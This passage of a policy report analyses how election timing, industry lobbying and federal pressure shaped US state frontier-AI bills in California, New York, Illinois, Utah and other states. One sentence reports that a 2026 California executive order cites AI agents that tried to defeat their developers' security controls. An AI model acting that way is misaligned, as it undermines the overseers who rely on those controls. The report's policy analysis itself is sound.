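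| Federal context | A federal institute was writing guidance; Congress was working on AI bills | Congress had enacted nothing and had just rejected a ban on state AI laws |
| Governor's situation | In his last term; a Californian, Kamala Harris, was the Democratic candidate for president | In his last term; a leading critic of President Trump |
| Decision | Veto, one day before the deadline | Signature, 13 days before the deadline |

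Newsom's political prospects were much the same in 2024 and 2025. The state constitution barred him from a third term, and people in both parties already discussed him as a candidate for president in 2028. In both years, anyone with that ambition had reasons to keep the technology industry's goodwill and to avoid looking indifferent to its dangers. Those incentives cannot by themselves explain why he vetoed the first bill and signed the second.

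### What the calendar explains, and what the text explains

The record doesn't support the conclusion that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because an election was near and signed SB 53 because none was. According to his veto message, he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days, with the same election approaching. He also signed SB 53 five weeks before the special election of 4 November 2025 on new congressional districts, and he was leading the campaign for them.

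A more specific version of the election-timing argument is more plausible. In 2024 Harris was running for president with support from technology donors, and Republicans could have used a strict California AI law against her. By the autumn of 2025, a Democratic governor could present the same kind of law as an answer to Washington's inaction, roughly as Newsom did in his signing message. But there is no direct evidence that the presidential race influenced the veto, and there is only one presidential election to judge by.

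The changes to the text explain more, though not in the way Newsom's veto message suggests. His main objection in 2024 was that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, regardless of their use. SB 53 kept the same computing threshold, also ignored use, and reserved its heaviest duties for companies with high revenue. The trade groups made this point in 2025, quoting the working group's warning against thresholds based on a developer's size, since a small company such as China's DeepSeek could build a risky model. If scope had been the decisive problem, Newsom should have vetoed SB 53 as well.

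SB 53 did meet one of Newsom's concerns, that the rules should adapt. From 2027 the state's technology department will recommend updates to the definitions every year, although only the legislature can adopt them. The larger differences were that SB 53 dropped the fines for harm, the shutdown requirement, the audits and the power to keep a dangerous model off the market, none of which the veto message had mentioned. These provisions would have cost developers the most. Removing them made the bill easier for Newsom to sign and moved Anthropic from cautious approval to an endorsement. It made less difference in the legislature, where the Senate's final votes were almost the same in both years.

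The sequence looks more like the failed first bids that Charles Cameron describes than like Gilmour's blame game, because Wiener had nothing to gain by embarrassing a governor of his own party. Wiener learned from the veto that SB 1047 had gone too far, and the working group's report gave him a list of measures that Newsom would find awkward to refuse.

The legislative calendar had a clearer effect than the election. Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill a month after the legislature had finished, so he and Wiener could not negotiate a revised version that year, and the next bill had to begin in a new session. There was less time pressure in 2025, because SB 53 had already passed the Senate and could have resumed in January 2026 if the September talks had failed. Wiener still accepted heavy cuts to finish that month. He may have preferred a weaker law to another round in an election year, or he may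 have thought he had reached the limit of what Newsom would sign.

### A better law, or a lost year

Newsom's office and the working group's leaders presented SB 53 as the product of careful study. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025), Li, Cuéllar and Chayes said that the law moved the state towards the principles in their report, and Wiener thanked Newsom for convening the group and helping to refine the bill. The day after the signing, Lima-Strong (2025) suggested in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law* that SB 53 could serve as a template for other states, and New York and Illinois later enacted similar laws. SB 1047, with its harm-based fines and its review of cloud customers, probably would not have spread as fast.

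The opposing view is that the veto replaced a strong law with a weak one and delayed regulation. Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor of SB 1047, argued in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that Newsom had forfeited the country's "most promising opportunity" for AI guardrails. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry had also weakened SB 53. California laws normally take effect on the following 1 January, so the veto moved the start of regulation from 2025 to 2026.

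No incident on the scale that either bill addressed happened in 2025, so the delay itself probably did little direct harm. The weaker text is the more serious problem, and it undercuts the claim that study produced a better law. The working group had stressed independent evaluation of developers' safety practices, but legislators removed the audits from SB 53. It had also advised against thresholds based on a company's size, but legislators raised one from $100 million to $500 million. Most of SB 53's added political support came from these cuts, which did not follow from the group's evidence.

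If Newsom had signed SB 1047, the law might not have survived in its original form. Developers would have had strong reasons to challenge it in court, and in 2025 it would have given backers of the federal moratorium a much stronger example of the state regulation they wanted to stop.

### California in 2026

Two years after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom returned to some of its ideas. On 9 September 2026 he signed SB 813, by the Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney, and a companion bill, AB 1405. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations that verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may carry out the AI audits that state law calls for, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance,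 a trade association, opposed them, arguing that they would create a separate Californian regime. Neither law restored the requirement that frontier developers hire an auditor, which legislators had cut from SB 53.

On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived the idea of a "kill switch", or emergency shutdown mechanism, which had been part of the bill he vetoed. The order was also meant to speed up oversight and advance independent safety audits, according to *Newsom advances AI 'kill switch' mandate under new California executive order* (Cirrone, 2026). The preamble to *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI, and to AI agents that tried to defeat their developers'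 security controls.

Newsom moved towards stricter rules less than seven weeks before an election, which is further evidence that a nearby election does not by itself stop a governor from acting. But the legislature had finished its work on 31 August, so he could not ask it for a new statute. An executive order directs state agencies, so requiring private companies generally to build a shutdown mechanism would probably need a law.

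A final batch of AI bills, signed on 30 September, mostly protected workers, patients and consumers. The bill most relevant to catastrophic risk, AB 1864, requires companies that make synthetic genetic material to verify customers and check their orders, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

Xavier Becerra, a Democrat and former California attorney general and US health secretary, won the 3 November election to succeed Newsom (Kuang 2026, *It's official*). He takes office on 4 January 2027. The new legislature opens on 7 December 2026 with no bills carried over, and most of the bills it passes in its first year will reach Becerra in September 2027. He will then be more than three years from re-election, and SB 53 will have been in force for most of two years.

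## New York and Illinois: laws negotiated by governors seeking re-election

Newsom could not run for governor again when he decided on his two frontier bills. The Democratic governors who signed the next two state laws, Kathy Hochul of New York and JB Pritzker of Illinois, were both seeking re-election in November 2026. Hochul signed the RAISE Act more than ten months before that election, after making legislators agree to replace nearly all of it. Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 as the legislature had passed it, four months before the election. If a nearby election made governors cautious, we would expect Pritzker, rather than Hochul, to have demanded cuts.

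### How New York's calendar helps its governor

New York's legislature normally meets from January to June and leaves most of its work to the end. In 2023 it approved nearly 900 bills, more than 600 of them in June, according to NYPIRG's *Governor Hochul Has a Busy Week* (2023). Once a bill formally reaches the governor, she has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it.

New York's legislature could send the governor every bill at once, but its leaders usually wait until her office asks for each one. Governor Hochul's staff often take longer over controversial or legally complex bills outside her agenda, according to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Hochul signs more bills into law as year ends* (2025). Many of the year's hardest decisions therefore come in December, when legislators have been out of session for six months. If a bill is still waiting at the new year, the governor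 has 30 days to decide, and it dies if she does nothing, according to City & State (2024).

By 22 December, Hochul had signed 713 of the bills passed in 2025 and vetoed 140, according to City & State's *Hochul's year-end vetoes and signatures* (2025). That is about one veto in six, close to Newsom's rate in 2019. Unlike Newsom, she can also sign a bill in return for a chapter amendment. The governor and the leaders of both chambers privately agree on changes, the governor signs the original bill, and the legislature passes a second bill with the changes early the next year.

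*Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), by the open-government group Reinvent Albany, gives a hypothetical example. The legislature cuts the limit on donations to candidates for governor from $18,000 to $2,000. The governor dislikes the bill but would look bad vetoing it, so she signs it after legislators promise to raise the new limit to $12,000. The promise is not legally binding, and the $2,000 limit is the law until the second bill passes. Even so, the group knew of no case in which a promised amendment had failed. In 2019 the state Senate's new Democratic majority passed six amendments to bills from the previous, Republican-led Senate.

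Chapter amendments benefit governors a lot, because a complicated amendment three months later gets much less attention than a veto of a popular bill. The bill's sponsors are in a weak position by December, since refusing the changes risks a veto that would force them to pass the bill again. But sponsors can also benefit. If California had chapter amendments, Newsom could have negotiated cuts to SB 1047 and signed it instead of vetoing it.

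### The RAISE Act's six-month wait

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act came from Assemblymember Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats. It passed both chambers on 12 June 2025 (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). The bill would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to the state (New York State Senate, 2025, *Responsible AI safety and education act*). It would also have barred them from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much like the rule in the bill Newsom had vetoed.

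After industry groups failed to stop the RAISE Act in New York's 213-member legislature, they had only Governor Hochul left to persuade. In November, the trade groups NetChoice and the American Innovators Network were pressing her to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). In December, Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their lobbying money in the state on bills like this one. The bill's supporters included unions, investors and Geoffrey Hinton, and Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* cited a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers backed it.

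The legislature delivered the bill to Hochul in early December. On 9 December she sent back a version that replaced the original text with an almost word-for-word copy of California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) and The American Prospect. City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reported that Hochul and the legislature had apparently reached a stalemate.

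They settled within the ten days, and Hochul signed on 19 December, the deadline for nearly all the bills still on her desk. The final agreement was based on the California law, but legislators won several additions, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days, and would have to report any incident they reasonably believed had happened. Their safety plans would have to describe "in detail" how they "handle" risks, rather than how they "approach" them, as in California's law. A new state office would oversee the law.

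In her approval message, which Berman and Oberfield quote, Hochul objected that the original bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". This is a fair criticism of the ban on unreasonable risk, since the bill did not say how much risk was unreasonable. It is a weaker argument for the rest of the rewrite, which also changed the penalties and the spending threshold for covered companies, even though the original bill gave exact figures for both.

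### The text that passed and the text that takes effect

The follow-up bill, S 8828, appeared on 6 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It repealed the entire original article and replaced it with a new one. The Assembly passed it on 11 March and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*.

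The replacement bill became law about a week after the original act was due to take effect on 19 March, the ninetieth day after Hochul signed it. On a literal reading, New York therefore had a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models until the replacement moved the start date to 1 January 2027.

The table compares the June 2025 bill with the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which is the version that takes effect.

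| | As passed in June 2025 | As it takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Those that have spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm in question | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
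| Dangerous models | No release if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban; the developer must publish and follow its own safety framework |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, with the attorney general bringing cases |
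| Start date | 90 days after signature | Fixed date, a little over a year after signature |

The change from spending to revenue matters because a company can train a very capable model with investors' money before it earns much. City & State noted that the spending test would also have reached Chinese developers, whose revenue is generally lower. The June text also covered a smaller, cheaper model trained on a frontier model's outputs if the developer spent more than $5 million on computing for it.

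The reporting deadline stayed the same, but developers have to report fewer incidents. Under the June text, the theft of a model or a critical failure of a developer's controls counted as a safety incident if it gave clear evidence of increased risk. The final text adopts California's narrower definition, which counts theft or loss of control only if someone is hurt. The San Francisco Public Press described the same change in California as turning an early warning system into a way of documenting disasters afterward. The narrower definition probably matters more than the lower fines, because an agency that hears mostly about incidents in which people were hurt can do little to prevent such injuries in the first place.

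The final law is stronger than the June bill in some ways. As in California, large developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must also file statements about their ownership and pay the cost of running the scheme. The office can write regulations and may consider extra reporting requirements, so even without a new statute it could restore some of what legislators lost. Its first annual report is due in 2028.

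Gounardes told City & State that legislators had passed "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said the deal proved that states could go further than California's SB 53. Both claims were reasonable in December 2025, when SB 53 was the only other frontier AI law. But the sponsors had lost the release ban and the spending test, and the maximum fine had been cut by 90%.

### Illinois: sixteen days in May

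Illinois legislators aim to pass bills by 31 May. Under the state constitution, a bill passed after that date cannot take effect before June of the following year unless three-fifths of the members of each chamber agree. The constitution also requires each chamber to read a bill on three different days, which makes it hard to pass a new proposal that emerges in mid-May. Legislators get round this by keeping nearly empty bills in reserve and filling them in later.

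SB 315 was one of these. It began in January 2025 as a technical change to the title section of a law on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including cybersecurity regulation was introduced*. It reached the stage before a final Senate vote that March, then did not advance for over a year. On 11 May 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed an amendment that turned it into a frontier AI bill.

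According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a Senate committee approved the new text 13 to 0 on 13 May, and the Senate passed it 52 to 5 on 21 May after adopting four amendments. That day the House extended its deadline to 31 May. On 25 May it voted 66 to 29 to suspend a procedural rule for the bill, and on 27 May, 16 days after the text was filed, it passed the bill 110 to 0.

The text was new, but a separate bill with the same title was already before the Senate, and OpenAI had testified on frontier regulation in April. Legislators could also start from two enacted laws, California's and New York's. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies the thresholds of both, along with New York's reporting deadline and penalties. Like California's law, it requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" risks.

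The Illinois law's main addition was an annual audit, which California's legislators had cut from SB 53. From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor in which they have no financial interest, give it the unredacted documents it needs, and publish a redacted copy of its report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, including the requirement to follow its own. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a nonprofit that helped to shape the bill, said that a developer could pass the audit and still release a risky model (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

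The audits were also the main point of dispute. According to *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026), the head of the American Innovators Network complained that the audits broke a plan for "three states all following the same framework". John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, said the first version would have let his next-door neighbour be an auditor. Later amendments defined who could do the audits and moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. They drew on requests from the state's emergency management agency, Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans, and Curran became a co-sponsor.

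The new deadline delayed only some of the law's duties. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must file ownership statements and pay fees from that date. Some other duties, including the audits and publishing a safety framework, do not apply until 2028.

After a bill passes in Illinois, the legislature has 30 days to send it to the governor, who then has 60 days to act before it becomes law automatically. The governor can also send it back with specific changes, which the legislature can accept by majority vote, so the bargaining that happens privately in New York can happen publicly in Illinois. SB 315 cleared the legislature on 29 May, which gave Pritzker until late August at most. He had promised to sign it shortly after the House vote, according to an NBC News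 story reposted by Ubiratã Online, and he signed it on 6 July.

### The threat from Washington

Hochul and Pritzker both acted while the federal government was trying to override state AI laws. President Trump signed an executive order against such laws on 11 December 2025, two days after Hochul sent legislators her rewrite of the RAISE Act. She signed the act eight days after the order (Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, 2026, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*).

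The order may have helped both sides of the New York negotiation. Copying California gave the industry much of the uniformity it wanted, and Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group, welcomed the result as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy" in the absence of federal action. Signing any frontier law also let Hochul oppose Trump, and she wrote on X that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI". A veto a week after the order would have looked like giving in to it. The order does little to explain the rewrite itself, though, since industry groups had wanted those cuts for months.

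The main reason Illinois legislators gave for acting was the lack of a federal law. "We are not willing to wait for Congress to act," Edly-Allen said at the signing. Pritzker blamed Congress and the president for doing nothing, and said many of them were "captive to special interests". OpenAI had told a state Senate committee in April that it preferred federal leadership, but that California, New York and Illinois could create "a de facto national direction" by passing similar laws.

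On 4 June, after the Illinois House vote, Obernolte and Trahan released their federal draft, which included three years of preemption. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the draft had no equivalent of New York's and Illinois's ownership filings, so preemption would probably have ended them without a replacement. Pritzker signed the Illinois bill a month later anyway. He had little to lose, because federal preemption would have left Illinois without the law whether or not he signed, and one more state law made preemption harder to pass.

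Illinois also lets developers comply with its law by following an equivalent federal one, but only if the federal law requires independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent. New York's version of this clause covers only incident reporting.

### Whether re-election shaped the two laws

The election does not explain why Hochul took six months to decide. Nearly all the important bills of 2025 waited until December, whatever their subject, and the wait brought her decision closer to the election. A governor who wanted to keep an AI law away from the campaign would have asked the legislature to send the bill in the summer of 2025, more than 15 months before the election. Delay would be more useful in an even-numbered year, when a New York governor can leave a difficult bill until after the November vote. An Illinois governor can't do this with a bill passed in May, because the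 deadline for a decision falls about ten weeks before the election.

There is a better case that re-election softened the RAISE Act. Hochul was raising money for her campaign while she was considering the bill. The American Prospect reported recent fundraisers for her by Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who opposed the bill, and by Tech:NYC, whose representative had said the group wanted something closer to California's law. In the week of the rewrite, a super PAC funded partly by OpenAI's president began advertising against Bores, who was running for Congress. Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* quoted a person who had read the governor's changes as saying, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her."

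This is one anonymous person's guess, and Hochul's office told Transformer that donations had no effect on government decisions. Bores, on the other side, had also held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. The industry would have lobbied any governor against the bill, even one who was not running again, but the campaign also let it try to influence her through donations and the threat of hostile advertising.

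The form of the deal suited a candidate. A veto would have angered supporters of a bill that polled well, and signing the original would have angered donors in the technology industry. By signing with a promise of amendments, Hochul could announce that New York was "setting the national standard" while Tech:NYC thanked her for her leadership. The January 2027 start date also meant that no company would face a penalty under the law before the election. The date has an ordinary explanation, since the state had to set up a new office first, and no public statement from Hochul or the sponsors connects it with the campaign.

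Pritzker signed SB 315 much closer to his election, and there is no sign that this delayed or weakened the bill. The election may have encouraged him to sign quickly, since the law gave him a bipartisan achievement and a chance to criticise Washington four months before the vote. The 31 May deadline is a simpler explanation for the legislature's speed. Every Illinois House seat was also up for election in November, and no member voted against the bill, so members evidently saw little electoral risk in regulating frontier developers.

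Pritzker also had less to negotiate because the largest developers had got much of what they wanted before the bill reached him. Anthropic had helped with the amendments, OpenAI supported the bill, and both had two years to plan around similar state laws before the audits began. In New York, the companies that had lost in the legislature in June could still appeal to the governor in December.

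## Election timing against other explanations in the states

Democrats controlled California, New York and Illinois, so separating the effect of election timing from that of party control requires looking at bills in other states, especially bills that failed or had Republican sponsors. Some of the most useful cases are not frontier AI laws.

### The frontier bills side by side

Frontier bills made up only 2.9% of the state AI bills counted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025). On 3 March 2026, the *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, listed 13 active bills in ten states with provisions aimed at frontier or other general-purpose models. It did not list Illinois SB 315, because that was still a bill about predatory loans.

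Five such bills have reached a governor: the four already described and Connecticut's SB 5, which Ned Lamont, a Democrat, signed in May 2026. SB 5 is a broad law covering chatbots, hiring software and much else, and it is not included in the conservative think tank AEI's comparison of the enacted frontier laws, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Its frontier part has coverage thresholds similar to those in Illinois. The frontier developers it covers must give employees an anonymous way to report risks, and must regularly update company leaders on how they are handling them, according to *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* (Duball and White, 2026).

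The table also includes two frontier bills that failed or lost their frontier provisions in Republican states.

| Bill | Outcome | Months to next general election | Party control and governor | Main demands | Largest developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | 1 (legislature); 25 (governor's office) | Democratic; governor barred from running again | Prevent critical harm, withhold unreasonably risky models, audits | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed; Anthropic cautiously favourable |
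| California SB 53 | Signed, September 2025 | 13 | Democratic; same governor | Disclosure and incident reports | Anthropic in favour |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed in return for a rewrite, December 2025 | 10½ | Democratic; governor seeking re-election | Release ban cut; disclosure and incident reports kept | Trade groups opposed the original |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Signed, May 2026 | 5 | Democratic; governor seeking re-election | Internal reporting channel | Not reported |
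| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, July 2026 | 4 | Democratic; governor seeking re-election | Disclosure, incident reports, annual audit | OpenAI and Anthropic in favour |
| Utah HB 286 | Died in the House, March 2026 | 8 (legislature); 32 (governor's office) | Republican; never reached the governor | Disclosure and incident reports | Not reported |
| Tennessee SB 2171 | Lost its frontier provisions, April 2026 | 7 | Republican; governor barred from running again | Frontier model and chatbot rules | Not reported |

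The known AI bills that passed one chamber and then died were mainly about subjects other than frontier AI. LexBlog (2026), a network of legal blogs, describes two in Connecticut, where the Senate passed AI bills in 2024 and 2025 and the House dropped them after Governor Lamont threatened vetoes. In Florida, the Senate passed an "AI Bill of Rights" in a 2026 special session, but the House did not pass it.

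The sample is too small for statistics, with five decisions by four governors and only one veto. Anything unique to SB 1047 will appear to explain the veto perfectly, and the bill was unusual in several ways. It was the only one of the five decided in a presidential election year, had the harshest penalties, and faced open opposition from three of the largest developers. A factor that had no effect and applied to only one of the five bills would still have a one in five chance of applying to the vetoed one.

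With that caution, the table gives little support to the idea that governors avoid frontier bills near an election. Of the governors who signed, Pritzker was the closest to polling day, and his law has the most demanding audit rule. The one veto came a month before a general election, but Newsom was not on the ballot. Lamont was more accommodating five months before his election than he had been 18 or 30 months before it. The election may have made him keener to sign, but the bill had also changed, and Duball and White call SB 5 a compromise reached after three years of debate. Nor did a distant election guarantee a signature. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Newsom rejected a bill restricting automated decisions about workers in 2025, a year without a general election, and that legislators passed a new version in 2026.

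### Utah and the White House

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google sales manager, introduced Utah's HB 286. The bill had almost the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53. As in California, large developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to the state within 15 days. The bill would also have required a child protection plan for popular chatbots and let whistleblowers sue. It contained no release ban or audit requirement, so it was about as demanding as SB 53.

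A Utah House committee approved the bill 8–0 on 27 January 2026, with two members absent (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). On 12 February the White House sent the Republican leader of the state Senate a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). The administration said it was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill" that went against its AI agenda. It gave no specific objection and proposed no amendment. Axios made the memo public three days later in *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026).

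House leaders then put the bill on hold. Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's worry about states legislating on national security, and that the House would keep studying the subject (Cabrera (2026), in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*). When the session ended on 6 March, the House filed HB 286 with the bills that had not passed, according to BillTrack50 (2026). The short session helped the bill's opponents, because three weeks of delay were enough to stop it without a vote.

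Fiefia sponsored another AI bill that session, the Companion Chatbot Safety Act, which would protect children from harmful chatbot relationships. It passed the House in February and went to the Senate. Both bills came before the same chamber eight months before the same election, but the White House had objected only to the first. President Trump's executive order on state AI laws exempts child safety measures, so the chatbot bill did not conflict with federal policy.

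This is the best evidence in any state that something other than election timing decided the outcome. The comparison is imperfect because the chatbot bill was also narrower and easier to explain to parents.

Opposing the White House does not seem to have hurt Fiefia with Republican voters. On 23 June he beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, by 69.5% to 30.5% in a primary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). (The article says HB 286 died in the Senate, but the legislative record shows it never left the House.) In September Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, asked Congress for a national framework that included whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports, much of what the state bill had contained. At the time, the president was calling concerns about AI a "HOAX", according to Gehrke's *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah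 governor calls for whistleblower protection* (2026).

Utah was not the only such case. In Tennessee, the Republican senator Ken Yager praised his bill to a committee on 24 March, but two weeks later he supported an amendment that removed its frontier rules and kept its chatbot rules. *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*, published by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, attributes the change to White House intervention and reports that bills in Nebraska and Florida also stalled or shrank under federal pressure. In Missouri, legislators considering a broad AI liability bill had to weigh the possible loss of $900 million in federal broadband money. Democratic governors were subject to the same federal order, but Hochul and Pritzker signed their states' bills anyway and criticised Washington when they did.

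### Virginia, Colorado and Texas

Three other states have passed broad AI bills that are not frontier bills. These bills still help separate the effect of the governor's own election from other influences.

Virginia's HB 2094 would have regulated "high-risk" AI, meaning systems that play a large part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on 24 March 2025, saying it would burden businesses and discourage investment. Virginia bars governors from serving consecutive terms, so he could not run for re-election that year, although his party faced a state election in November. A simpler explanation is that a Democratic legislature had sent a business-friendly Republican a bill that much of the industry disliked. Democrats won the governorship that November, which removed the obstacle of a Republican veto. But the Virginia measure that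 Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists in August 2026 is much more modest, and concerns the legislature's technology commission and independent organisations that verify AI systems.

Colorado's 2024 law also dealt with high-risk AI. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat in his final term, signed it that May despite "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), an update from the privacy group EPIC. The law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by their AI systems and to assess those systems' effects. It was due to start in February 2026. Attempts to amend it failed in the regular session of 2025, but legislators moved the start date to 30 June 2026 in a special session that summer.

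The law did not last until then. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it in April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the case. On 27 April a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing it, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* (2026). Legislators introduced a replacement four days later, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments, and relies on telling people when AI has influenced an important decision about them (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

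The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, and that date was unchanged as of 20 November (Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules*). The US Chamber of Commerce had asked for a later start, at least twelve months after the state publishes its final rules (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

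Legislators made the first change about 14 months before the November 2026 election and the second less than six months before it. Both times, companies would soon have to comply with the original law. Opponents evidently pushed hardest when compliance was close, regardless of when the election was. Polis was ineligible to run again throughout this period, and he signed both the strict version and the weaker one.

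The calendar limits election-year lawmaking more firmly in Texas. The legislature holds its regular session only in odd-numbered years, from January to about the end of May, so it never has to pass ordinary bills in a general election year. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who ran for re-election, signed HB 149 in June 2025, 17 months before his election. The bill's sponsor had first proposed rules similar to Colorado's, then cut them back mostly to bans on deliberate misuse. IAPP's tracker classes HB 149 as a law on AI systems in general, and it has been in effect since 1 January 2026.

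Texas holds no regular legislative session in election years, so it cannot be used to test how an approaching election affects AI bills. It is, however, an example of a state's schedule temporarily ruling out a law. Regardless of support, Texas could not have passed a frontier law in 2026 unless Abbott had called a special session. The next regular session opens on 12 January 2027.

### What research on governors has found

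Political scientists and economists have studied re-election incentives by comparing governors who can run again with those who cannot. The reasoning is that governors who can run again have a reputation to protect, so their choices should change once a term limit prevents them from running. The best-known study, *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices* (Besley and Case, 1995), covers US governors from 1950 to 1986. Besley and Case found that taxes and spending responded to a binding term limit, but only when the governor was a Democrat. An earlier version of the paper also found effects on minimum wages and workers' compensation rules.

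Later work makes the finding harder to apply. In *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011) point out that term-limited governors' tendency to tax and spend more had gradually disappeared. They separate two effects. Governors who can run again have more reason to work for voters, while governors in later terms are more experienced and have already won re-election once. The two effects are about the same size, so a second-term governor who cannot run again may perform about as well as a first-term governor who can.

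AI rarely decides a governor's race, so the closest parallel is List and Sturm (2006), which used state environmental policy from 1960 to 2000 to test whether elections affect policies that most voters ignore. It found strong effects from electoral incentives, although many scholars had assumed that lobbyists decide such issues. The effects arise because a governor who can run again may use a minor policy to win over voters who care mainly about that policy, and their direction depends on who those voters are. On this view, seeking re-election could push a governor towards frontier AI rules if worried parents or workers are the voters to win, and away from such rules if technology employees are.

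Research suggests that elections affect legislators' effort more than their opinions. LegBranch's *How do electoral incentives affect legislator behavior?* presents work by the political scientists Alexander Fouirnaies and Andrew Hall, who followed roughly 6,000 state legislators in states with term limits. Members who could no longer run sponsored fewer bills and missed more votes, but showed little sign of changing their ideological positions.

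None of these studies compares the months before an election with the months after one, so they test the term-limit explanation far better than the election-timing one. The AI cases do not fit the term-limit explanation well either. Newsom was barred from running again both when he vetoed one frontier bill and when he signed the next, and Lamont was free to run throughout the three years in which he opposed and then accepted AI bills.

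### The explanation that fits best

Opposition from people with influence over the decision-makers fits more of these cases than timing, term limits or the text alone. The White House had that influence over Republican legislators in Utah and probably in Tennessee. In Democratic states, the most important opponents were technology companies and their trade groups. Bills they strongly opposed were vetoed in California and rewritten in New York, while Pritzker signed without changes a bill that OpenAI and Anthropic supported. SB 53 fits less well because parts of the industry fought it to the end and lost, though legislators had already removed its audits and cut its fines.

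Strict bills usually face more opposition, because companies fight the rules that would cost them most. In the Democratic states it is therefore almost impossible to tell whether strictness or opposition mattered more. Utah is the exception, because HB 286 was mild but died after the White House opposed it. Every frontier law in the table came from a Democratic state, but party control cannot explain the veto of SB 1047, and Utah's Republicans had at first supported HB 286 unanimously in committee.

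The calendar still affects how easily opponents can win. In a short session, they need to delay a bill by only a few weeks, and in Texas a bill that misses one regular session normally waits two years for the next. In New York, a late decision gives opponents six more months to lobby the governor.

Utah could soon provide a better test. Fiefia will be in the state Senate when the next session begins in January 2027, nearly two years before the next legislative election. If Utah passes the text of HB 286 that session while the White House still opposes it, election timing will look much more important than it does now. If the bill passes only after the administration drops its objection, the case that the White House's opposition is the main explanation will be stronger.

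## Voters, campaign money and candidates

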